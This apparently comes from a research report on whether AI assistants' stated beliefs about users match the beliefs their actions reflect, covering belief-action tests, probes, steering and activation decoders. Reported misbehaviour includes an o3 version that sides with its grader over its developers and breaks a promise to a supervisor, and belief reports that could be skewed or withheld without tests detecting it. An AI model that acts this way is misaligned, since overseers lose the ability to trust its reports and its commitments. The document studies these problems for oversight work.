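Suppose a developer collects 200 conversations in which the assistant gave H3 a weight of 0.5, and the user did want private files out of sight in exactly 100 of them. The assistant hid the files in 100 conversations and sorted the folder in the other 100. The table shows two ways this could have turned out (the numbers are invented):

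| Action | Conversations | Users who wanted privacy, if the list is sufficient | Users who wanted privacy, if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide private files | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Sort into folders | 100 | 50 | 30 |

In the last column, the assistant hid files mostly for the users who wanted privacy, although it had given all 200 users the same weight. It must have picked up something about these users that affected its actions but did not appear in the list. An overseer who saw a weight of 0.5 for every user would have missed it.

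We can also measure the size of the failure by how much knowing the action improves predictions. Someone who knows only the weight should predict 0.5 for every user, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If they also know the action, they can predict 0.7 or 0.3, which reduces the error by 16%, to 0.21.

Sufficiency resembles the earlier condition for a list with no bypass, but is less strict because it detects only information about the truth. For example, an assistant that hid files more often on Tuesdays would pass, as long as users didn't care more about privacy on Tuesdays.

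The other condition, monotonicity, requires choices to shift consistently as the stated belief shifts. Let d_a be how much better action a is when H3 is true than when it is false, and let q_a(p) be how often the assistant takes that action when it gives H3 a weight of p. Then for any two weights p < p′,

Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

In other words, a higher weight on H3 should move the assistant towards actions that are better if H3 is true. Suppose the assistant can only hide or sort files. It passes if it hides files in 10% of conversations at a weight of 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.8, but fails if the figures are 10%, 60% and 30%. If it can also ask questions, these can become more common and then less common as the weight rises without a violation, because an assistant has most reason to ask when it is unsure. This is why the formula covers the whole mix of actions.

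The test is lenient because the utilities are unknown, so an assistant passes if any values of d fit its choices. An assistant that hid private files less often as its weight on H3 rose would also pass, since a decision maker with perverse preferences might do that. Monotonicity therefore shows that an assistant's actions vary with its stated beliefs in an orderly way, which helps in predicting the actions, but it doesn't show that they serve the user.

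### Results from medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four diagnosis tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatrician had built for babies and children with a fever or persistent crying. In each case, the language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The study tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

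Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of task and model setting. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, and another to predict it from the probability and the action together:

| Model setting | Average improvement from adding the action | Range over the four tasks | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
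| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 0.9 to 9.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | −0.1 to 18.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −3.5 to 22.4% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 5.0 to about 30% | 2 |

Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but a 5% improvement is large enough to matter to an overseer. In the example of the 200 conversations, it would mean that about 61 of the users whose files the assistant hid wanted privacy, compared with 39 of the others. The improvement also varied widely between tasks. Adding the action improved prediction by an average of 16% on heart disease (22% for DeepSeek-R1), but by only 2% on fever. GPT-5 with minimal effort failed the formal test on diabetes even though adding its action didn't improve the prediction at all.

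The models did better on monotonicity, which held strictly in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with the weaker form, which allows choices to stay the same but not to shift the wrong way. The only violation was Llama 4 Scout on fever. Llama's results on crying show that the tests measure different things. They had the widest monotonicity margin of all 16 combinations, but also the strongest statistical link between action and truth after accounting for the stated probability. Llama's stated probability was a good guide to the direction of its choices, but it left out much of the information Llama was using.

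Some of the failures may come from noise. If a model's estimate is 0.6 but it writes 0.5 one time and 0.7 another, its action will contain information about the estimate that the written number lacks, even though the model hasn't withheld anything. Correcting the numbers for systematic over- or underconfidence didn't restore sufficiency, but this correction can't remove random variation.

All of these tasks were medical, but the results plausibly apply to user intent too, because in both cases the model has to act on uncertain evidence. One difference is that users may not have decided what they want, so their intent may not have a definite answer the way a heart disease diagnosis does. Developers also train assistants heavily to respond to users' wishes, which could make beliefs about intent either more or less closely connected to action than beliefs about illness. A developer could run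 the same tests on intent by using simulated users with written profiles, like those in the experiments on GOOD and REVOIR, because the profiles supply the true answers.

### Why passing doesn't prove sincerity

Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's stated beliefs and actions meet both conditions, then some near-rational decision maker who really held those beliefs would have produced exactly the same data. So someone who sees only beliefs, actions and true answers, and makes no assumptions about utilities, can't apply a stricter test.

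An assistant could pass both tests and still mislead an overseer. Suppose it always writes half the weight it acts on, so that it writes 0.4 for H3 when it acts as though the weight were 0.8. Doubling the written weight recovers the original, so the action adds no information, and the actions still shift steadily as the written weight rises. Yet an overseer who read 0.4 would think the assistant considered H3 less likely than not. Comparing the written weights with how often H3 turned out to be true could expose the halving, but only if the assistant's hidden estimates were accurate.

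Sufficiency alone is even easier to satisfy. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that acted at random and reported random probabilities would pass, because its actions would contain no information about anything. They describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove a belief report than to proving it, and say the tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

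The tests also need hundreds of cases, so a developer can use them to decide whether a model's lists are generally trustworthy, but a user can't use them to check a particular list.

### Predicting decisions from a stated probability

In September 2026, Wilder, who had also worked on these tests, published a more favourable result with Smolin, an economist. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that each case has one hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and that every answer the model gives is a noisy reading of it. If this is a good description, they should be able to estimate the number from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

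The study gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. The domains were screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to work out from the conversation who is secretly eliminating the others. Werewolf is the closest of the three to inferring intent because the model has to judge a player's aims from what they say, although users don't normally try to hide their aims from an assistant.

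For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed a simple relationship:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

Here z is the hidden degree of belief, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). The constants α and β are fitted separately for each prompt. Requiring β to be positive builds in monotonicity, meaning that a higher belief always makes a "yes" more likely.

The hidden number predicted the strongest models' answers well. The main measure was concordance, the chance that a prediction correctly ranks two cases in which the model's answers differed. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

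The result that matters most for an intent list is the one for a single stated probability. For the best models, it recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. So a capable model's stated probability is a fairly good measure of the belief its decisions reflect, at least for these questions.

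This is compatible with the failures of sufficiency, because a number can predict most of a model's decisions and still leave out something that the decisions reveal. Smolin and Wilder also checked sufficiency using their inferred belief, and found average violations below 5% for highly capable models. That figure isn't comparable with the 5% in the medical tests, because it uses a different scale. Their test is also easier to pass, because they infer the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision being tested. But the result suggests that noise in a single written number accounts for part of the earlier failures.

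Some of the noise comes from differences in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then collected several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. Probabilities and decisions also predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

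This matters for an assistant like REVOIR, which weights its hypotheses and acts on them in separate prompts. If the action prompt made the model reconsider the whole conversation, it could reach a somewhat different belief from the one on the list, even though the underlying model is the same. An assistant that writes its list and then continues from it should show a closer match between its stated beliefs and its actions. Some designs instead remove the problem by passing only the list to the action step.

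### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

Models did much worse in earlier work. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models estimated how likely each event was, then saw the market's probability and placed bets. A model that puts an event at 60% when the market says 40% should bet that it will happen.

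The models' bets went in the direction their stated beliefs implied at most 79% of the time. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their own estimates in more than half of cases. For one of the two betting goals, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting at all would have been.

Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain these failures, because most of the models could bet correctly on artificial examples such as a coin toss. If seeing the market's probability moved a model's estimate part of the way towards it, the model should have bet less, not switched sides. The bets weren't random either, because their direction stayed largely the same when Pal and colleagues changed the betting goal, with a correlation of about 85 to 90%. Something stable was influencing the bets that the stated probability didn't capture.

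Pal and colleagues disagree with Smolin and Wilder partly because the two groups tested different models. The most recent model Pal and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Smolin and Wilder's strongest were versions of GPT-5.6, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rose with capability. The rest of the disagreement comes from different standards. Pal and colleagues check whether a model's bet follows from the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder fit a separate threshold for each kind of decision, so a model can be predictable without doing what its stated probability implies. For example, a model might accept bets only when its belief is above 75%, whatever the odds. It would violate Pal and colleagues' standard whenever it said 60% and turned down a favourable bet, but anyone who had learned its threshold could predict what it would do.

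Smolin and Wilder looked for thresholds like this by putting the same decision in three forms. They stated a threshold outright, such as 20%, said that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won four points or lost one. All three should lead to a "yes" whenever the probability is above 20%, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Weaker models used different thresholds for different wordings and were often more reluctant when the choice was a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, which also came closest to the thresholds they had been given.

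An overseer reading an intent list faces the same problem. Suppose the user has said that an exposed payslip would be four times as bad as an unnecessarily hidden file. The assistant should then hide the files whenever H3's weight is above 0.2. If it waits until the weight reaches 0.5, the list can accurately show a weight of 0.3 and the assistant will still leave the payslips on the screen. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It describes later work by Yamin and others in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting those the user specified. In that case, correcting the weights wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the utilities.

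Pal and colleagues also challenged models' answers and measured whether the models held on to the ones they were more confident about. Most models did this better when they had to state their confidence, so writing beliefs down had a mildly encouraging effect. But a list of intentions calls for different behaviour, since an assistant should normally give way when users correct it about what they want, however much weight it had put on a different intention.

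### Inferring a mental state without applying it

A model can also correctly identify what someone thinks but fail to use that information. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) separate recognising a person's mental state from predicting what the person will do because of it. In SimpleToM, one of their four benchmarks, each short story comes with a question of each kind and a third about whether the person's behaviour was reasonable. A story of this sort might describe milk that has gone off in a closed carton, followed by questions about whether a shopper knows the milk is off and whether the shopper will buy it.

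Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.5% overall, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. This score hid a large difference between tasks. The model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. It mostly chose the wrong behaviour, as if it were ignoring the mental state it had just identified.

Reminding the model of the mental state raised its score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding a small amount of training on related questions raised it to 69.7%. A list of intent hypotheses is also a kind of reminder, because the model sees the inference when it acts. The result suggests that such reminders can help a lot but may not be enough, since 63% is a modest score when guessing between the two options would give 50%.

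Reminders and examples didn't always help. Giving Llama a solved example improved its predictions of behaviour but lowered its score on judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Across the three models, the gap was between 21 and 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but at most 8.5 points on another benchmark, OpenToM. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the best current assistants. The models also predicted what story characters would do, which isn't the same as acting for a user.

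One experiment suggests that desires may be especially difficult for language models to infer consistently. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o two puzzles with the same logical structure. In one, a person chose between fruit in a nearby box and fruit in a distant basket, and in the other, between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in 90. GPT-4o's inferences about what the person believed were similar in both settings (a correlation of 0.78), but its inferences about what the person wanted showed little similarity (0.18). Within each setting, its predictions of actions also fitted poorly with the mental states it inferred from actions. The tests date from November 2024 and cover a single model, so they are weak evidence about current systems. They are still relevant to intent lists, which consist mostly of claims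 about what people want.

### Beliefs that nobody writes down

Even if a model's stated beliefs are imperfect, a stable unstated belief might still govern its behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested something close to this with a guessing game. A model secretly chose one of ten items and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, so that the question did not disturb the main game.

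The item the model named changed at least once in nearly every game. When the items were things such as animals, it changed in 11% to 38% of turns, depending on the model. A model could say "polar bear" early on and "panda" later, and every answer it had given would be true of both. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept to a choice only when the experimenters wrote it into the conversation.

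One explanation is that each time someone asked, the models produced an item that fitted the conversation so far, without having chosen one beforehand. If a user asks an assistant afterwards what it took a request to mean, the assistant might likewise produce an answer that fits the conversation. Writing the hypotheses down before the assistant acts fixes them at that point, though it doesn't guarantee that the assistant follows them.

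### When the grader wants something else

Even if the list accurately summarizes what the model believes about the user, the assistant could still be acting on a belief about something else. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often provides the reward, and a model may learn to do what it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell such a model apart from one that is trying to help users.

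Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the code. The grader gap for a style f is

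rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. This method can show that a belief affects behaviour because it changes the belief and observes what happens to the behaviour. The tests of sufficiency and monotonicity only observe beliefs and actions together.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader over users more than the earlier ones did. They also sided more with the grader when the documents set it against OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the degree to which the models favored one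 over the other changed much less between versions, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

In another test, the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership on whether an agent should finish a task at any cost or be honest. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, which it then needed to complete the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

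| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, the late version correctly described what its developers wanted, writing that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned about what the grader would accept, made a promise and broke it.

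There are several reasons for caution. OpenAI never released these versions, and safety training might have changed their behaviour. On two of the four main programming evaluations, the increase was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model rather than a fault in the method.

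Checking the hypotheses in an intent list is therefore not enough. Suppose a grader had rewarded an assistant for every gigabyte it freed. The assistant could correctly give H3 a weight of 0.9 and still delete the installers. An overseer who read only the list would find nothing to correct, and raising H3 to 1 might not save any files. The overseer would have to compare the list with the planned action to notice the mismatch. Testing for sufficiency and monotonicity might not reveal the problem in advance either. If users in the test cases usually wanted what the grader rewarded, the assistant's actions would follow its list closely until a user wanted something else.

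### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an intent list can be part of that text, so evidence about written reasoning is relevant to intent lists. The latest findings are mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time, though *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that an account that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by restarting small Qwen3 models many times from every point in their solutions to maths problems. In one solution, two steps both read like routine self-checks, but one had no effect and the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about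 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. Harder problems were more likely to contain at least one step that mattered, which fits the view that written reasoning has more influence when a model needs it. If the same is true of intent lists, they may have the least influence on requests that the model treats as easy. These probably include "clean up my downloads folder" when the model has already settled on the wrong interpretation.

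## Can an overseer read beliefs about the user from inside the model?

A model's actions can reflect information about the user that its written list leaves out. That information must be somewhere in the model, so some researchers propose looking for it there. In this approach, developers keep an end-to-end model and don't ask it for a list. Overseers read the model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and try to change any wrong beliefs there.

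In the downloads example, an overseer would look inside the model as it processes the remark about the presentation, checking for signs that it represents the user as worried about privacy. The assistant would never write down H1, H2 and H3.

### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a row of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes the row to the next layer. A single activation rarely means anything obvious to a person.

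A linear probe is a formula that estimates one fact from a row of activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. To build one, researchers collect many conversations for which they know the answer, record the activations, and find the weights and constant that best predict the answer. Suppose a row had only three numbers, 0.2, −1.1 and 0.7, and a probe for "the user is worried about privacy" had the weights 1, −0.5 and 2 and a constant of −1. The sum would be 0.2 + 0.55 + 1.4 − 1 = 1.15, which the standard formula converts to a probability of 0.76. This estimate is a decoded belief, whereas a stated belief is the answer the model gives when someone asks.

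Steering means changing the activations during a run to change the model's behaviour. The simplest method adds or subtracts a multiple of the probe's weights. Subtracting half of each weight from the row above leaves −0.3, −0.85 and −0.3, and the probe now gives 0.19. The arithmetic guarantees that drop, but only an experiment can show whether the rest of the model uses the same numbers, and so whether the assistant also stops hiding the payslips.

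Models do seem to contain readable information about the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions of this kind for implicit inferences about the user in several open-weight chatbots, whose internal numbers anyone can download. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

### The flight experiment

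Tsvilodub and colleagues reused the flight task from earlier work, along with models already trained on it, to test whether a model uses the beliefs that a probe can decode. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and is then shown which one the traveller preferred. The traveller has a hidden preference between −1 and 1 for each feature. A flight's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching preference, and the traveller always picks the flight with the highest score. The ideal assistant is an ordinary computer program that updates its beliefs about the preferences by Bayes' rule and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

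The main comparison is between two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The "Bayes-trained" copy learned to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, and the "answer-trained" copy learned from the flights that travellers actually preferred. Training on correct answers isn't necessarily better, because the evidence often doesn't determine the answer. Even in the last round, the ideal assistant picks the traveller's favourite only 81% of the time. Its recommendations give a model examples of reasonable guesses, including ones that turn out wrong.

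Tsvilodub and colleagues set four requirements for calling a model a Bayesian decision maker, each harder to meet than the one before:

1. It recommends what the ideal assistant would.
2. Its activations contain the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes.
3. Its recommendations depend on those beliefs.
4. It turns the beliefs into a choice as an expected-utility calculation would.

| Measure | Bayes-trained | Answer-trained |
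|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant (chance is 0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Distance of decoded beliefs from the ideal ones (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Recommendation follows an altered belief (chance is 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when a program calculates the choice from the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Both models meet the first two requirements to some extent. A probe that treated every preference value as equally likely would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, compared with the distances in the second row. The original model did about as badly before either kind of training. So both kinds of training gave the model beliefs about the traveller, and the Bayes-trained copy had more accurate beliefs.

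The third row matters most to an overseer. To alter a belief, the experimenters averaged the model's activations over the 500 training conversations with the strongest evidence of a particular preference, such as a liking for long flights. They then mixed this average equally with the activations for a new conversation. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the ideal assistant's would change and otherwise stay the same. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's success rates in these two situations, so a model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5.

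The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77, and adding random numbers of the same size had almost no effect. The answer-trained model scored 0.52. Its activations contained beliefs about the traveller, but altering them hardly changed its recommendations.

Even in the Bayes-trained model, an overseer would have to know where to intervene. Changing the activations at a single layer and position had no effect, so the experimenters changed eight layers and more than 30 positions together. The intervention worked best around layers 15 to 22 of 42 and had no effect in the upper layers, although a probe could still decode the belief there. An overseer who probed only the upper layers could therefore read the belief accurately but could not correct it by intervening there.

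### An explicit decision step

For the fourth requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the decoded beliefs to a separate program, which chose the flight. Suppose the probes give average preferences of −0.6 for price, −0.3 for stops and −0.1 for duration, and the traveller doesn't care about departure time. With every feature scaled from 0 to 1, a cheap flight with one stop might have a price of 0.2, stops of 0.5 and a duration of 0.5. Its expected utility is −0.12 − 0.15 − 0.05 = −0.32. A more expensive direct flight with a price of 0.7, no stops and a duration of 0.2 gets −0.42 − 0 − 0.02 = −0.44, so the program recommends the cheap one.

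An explicit decision step raised the answer-trained model's agreement with the ideal assistant from 0.69 to 0.78, but raised the Bayes-trained model's by only 0.02. The answer-trained model therefore had information about the traveller that it didn't fully use, and the decision step recovered part of it. The rest of its shortfall came from the beliefs themselves. When the experimenters altered its beliefs using averages from the Bayes-trained model, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77.

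This supports one half of the case for intent hypotheses, computing the action from a separate record of beliefs. It doesn't support the other half, writing those beliefs down in words, because nobody had to do that. A developer could decode an assistant's beliefs, let the user correct them, and have a planner like the one in CLIPS act on the result. But while a flight's utility can be computed in one line of arithmetic, the utility of hiding a payslip would probably have to come from another language model.

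The results are also less general than they appear in the table. The experimenters tuned the intervention's layers and positions on the Bayes-trained model, which may have disadvantaged the answer-trained model. The probes were trained on the ideal assistant's beliefs, so some of the improvement from the explicit step could come from the probes rather than the model. When Tsvilodub and colleagues repeated the work with two other small models, altering beliefs had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B, even after Bayesian training. The explicit step helped both versions of Qwen by about the same amount.

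Decoded beliefs can be badly calibrated too. When some of the traveller's choices were random, the probes' decoded beliefs were much too confident, perhaps because the training data had contained no random choices. Real users are inconsistent, so an overseer shouldn't trust a decoded weight of 0.9 without testing the probe on people who behave like the users it will be applied to.

### Assumptions about what people want

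Preferences about flights are numbers, and the experimenters knew the correct values. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied beliefs closer to intent hypotheses. They suspected that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, often comes from the model's wrong assumption about what the user is looking for.

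In one study, researchers asked models to write three possible "mental models" of the user, each with a probability, before replying. The result is very nearly a list of weighted intent hypotheses. For example, when one user admitted to parking in spaces reserved for pregnant women and asked whether that was really so bad, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.5 to frustration with exclusive parking, 0.3 to a wish for justification and 0.2 to rebellion against norms.

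Across three collections of personal dilemmas, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12 to 16% of these lists. For posts asking an online forum whether the poster had behaved badly, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's lists and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In ordinary chats, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing. People who judged a sample of the lists picked the top-ranked assumption over the fifth- and tenth-ranked ones more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The margin is modest, but all three options were usually plausible.

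To connect the lists to the models' internals, Cheng and colleagues had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as how much the user wants emotional support or objectivity. They then trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 64% of the variation on average, and 91% for emotional support. The probes also ranked a high-scoring message above a low-scoring one 81 to 85% of the time. The smaller model's figures were somewhat lower.

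Many of the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini rather than the Llama model whose activations the probe read. A probe trained on those scores shows that Llama's activations contain the information needed to predict them, which isn't quite the same as showing what Llama assumes. Probes trained on the larger Llama model's own scores did slightly better than the others, which is mildly reassuring.

Steering along the probes' directions to strengthen assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support" made the replies more validating and more evasive, and weakening the assumptions had the opposite effect. Steering directly against sycophancy worked about as well, but at worst it cut an automatic measure of answer quality by more than half, compared with about 10% for steering assumptions.

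The method's effects were weak and noisy when users suggested wrong answers to trivia questions, or asked about cancer treatment on the basis of a false belief. Steering can't give a model knowledge that it lacks. Cheng and colleagues also expected that strengthening the model's assumption that the user wants objectivity would reduce sycophancy, but the replies became more evasive. One explanation they offer is that less objective replies are more opinionated and therefore more direct. An overseer who strengthened this assumption without checking the replies would have made the problem worse without noticing.

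They also warn that successful steering doesn't establish that the model contains one particular assumption. The direction might affect some other, unidentified cause of the behaviour, or capture features of the wording that tend to accompany the assumption.

Their results also show that replies could become more sycophantic when models had to score their assumptions before replying. An overseer who asks for a written list may therefore change the behaviour the list was supposed to explain. A probe avoids this problem because reading the activations doesn't change them.

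### When the assumption itself is wrong

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models so readily assume people want reassurance because they are trained on text that people mostly wrote for other people. They gave participants the same questions in two settings. When a question was addressed to another person, participants thought the asker mainly wanted reassurance or empathy 94% of the time for statements written to invite reassurance and 68% of the time for forum posts. When participants imagined asking an AI system, the figures were 58% and 54%.

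The two groups answered slightly different questions. One group judged what the asker was seeking, and the other said what they would expect from an AI. That difference may explain part of the gap, but a further test with more similar instructions also found that people expect more information and practical help from an AI.

In Bayesian terms, the model's prior puts too much weight on "wants validation", and a few words from the user may not be enough to shift it. A developer could spot this pattern in the written lists and correct it for all users. A probe would also show it, if someone had thought to build one for validation.

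### Asking questions about activations

Building a separate probe for every possible belief would be a lot of work. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes a decoder that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations. The decoder is a language model that receives the activations and a question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and writes an answer.

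To train a decoder, researchers need examples with known answers, but they can't look up what a model believes. Choi and colleagues instead used "revealed beliefs", which they inferred from the model's replies. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has acted as though the user lives in Japan. The team generated prompts for 80 user attributes, kept those where the model's replies consistently showed the intended belief, and trained the decoder on the model's activations. The largest set contained about 109,000 examples.

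On real conversations, the decoder for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified the user's gender 61% of the time, against 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. In 73% of cases, the decoder's answer matched the belief revealed by the model's behaviour. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking directly gave the right answer 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the question format. These scores are poor for a question with two common answers, so much of the decoder's lead comes from how badly direct questions worked. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes a similar gap for age, where the model's activations strongly encoded the user's age group but its explicit reports tended to default to "child".

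Choi and colleagues also used their decoder for steering, by adjusting the activations until the decoder gave a chosen answer. A decoder that read one middle layer was as good at reading as one that read every layer, but much worse at steering. The decoder's answer switched to the new attribute, but the model's behaviour often stayed the same. This is the problem from the three-number example on a larger scale, and it resembles the result for the upper layers in the flight task. An overseer should check the model's behaviour to see whether a correction has worked, because the reading will change whether or not the behaviour does.

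In a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the decoder's answers easier to audit. An encoder reduces the activations at each word to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the decoder receives only those, so anyone can trace an answer to a short list of concepts. In one example, a model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason, and concepts related to liability were active.

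The concepts are still harder to read than an intent hypothesis. When the model inferred that one user was a man, the relevant concepts included "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". A specialist can guess why that concept helped, but it would mean little to a user who just wants to know whether the assistant has understood them.

### Editing beliefs inside the model

Two methods from 2026 come closer to allowing the edits that a written list allows. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded more accurate reconstructions. Nobody has to supply labels or decide in advance what to look for, so the descriptions can include beliefs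 that no one thought to ask about.

They used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated replies. A list of intent hypotheses might well have missed this belief, since it isn't about what the user wants.

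An overseer can also edit a description. The researchers turn the original and edited versions back into activations and steer the model with the difference. When a model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, and changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The steering worked about half the time, and some resulting lines were odd. Deleting a sentence from a list that feeds the planner is much more dependable, at least when nothing bypasses the list.

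The descriptions can also include made-up details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring ideas.

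In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a more compact approach, compressing a model's activations into 128 numbers that represent the user. During training, one copy of the model reads the conversation, and a second copy sees only a question about the user, such as their likely income. The 128 numbers are the only link between the copies. Training adjusts how the method writes and reads these numbers until the second copy gives the same answers as the model would after reading the conversation.

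In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the compact representation changed the model's answers about a chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random changes. The advantage was smaller in two other models. The edits also changed answers about each of the other attributes 37% of the time on average, so correcting the model's belief about a user's income might also alter its belief about their education. In a written list of hypotheses, by contrast, deleting one doesn't change the wording of the others.

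Most of these measurements concern the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, rather than its help with a task. But Holmov and colleagues also found that changing a model's belief about whether the user meant harm affected how often it refused harmful requests. Being able to edit a model's beliefs is therefore a security risk as well as an oversight tool, and a developer would need to restrict who can do it.

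In the same study, probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored 0.70. So a privacy probe trained on users who say "I care about my privacy" might miss a user who cares about privacy but only mentions a talk at three o'clock.

### What a reading measures

All these methods produce something that looks like the model's belief, but researchers trained them to match different things:

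| Method | What its training rewards it for matching | What an overseer should bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Probes in the flight task | The ideal assistant's beliefs | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Probes for assumptions | Scores that a language model wrote down | Errors in the written scores carry over |
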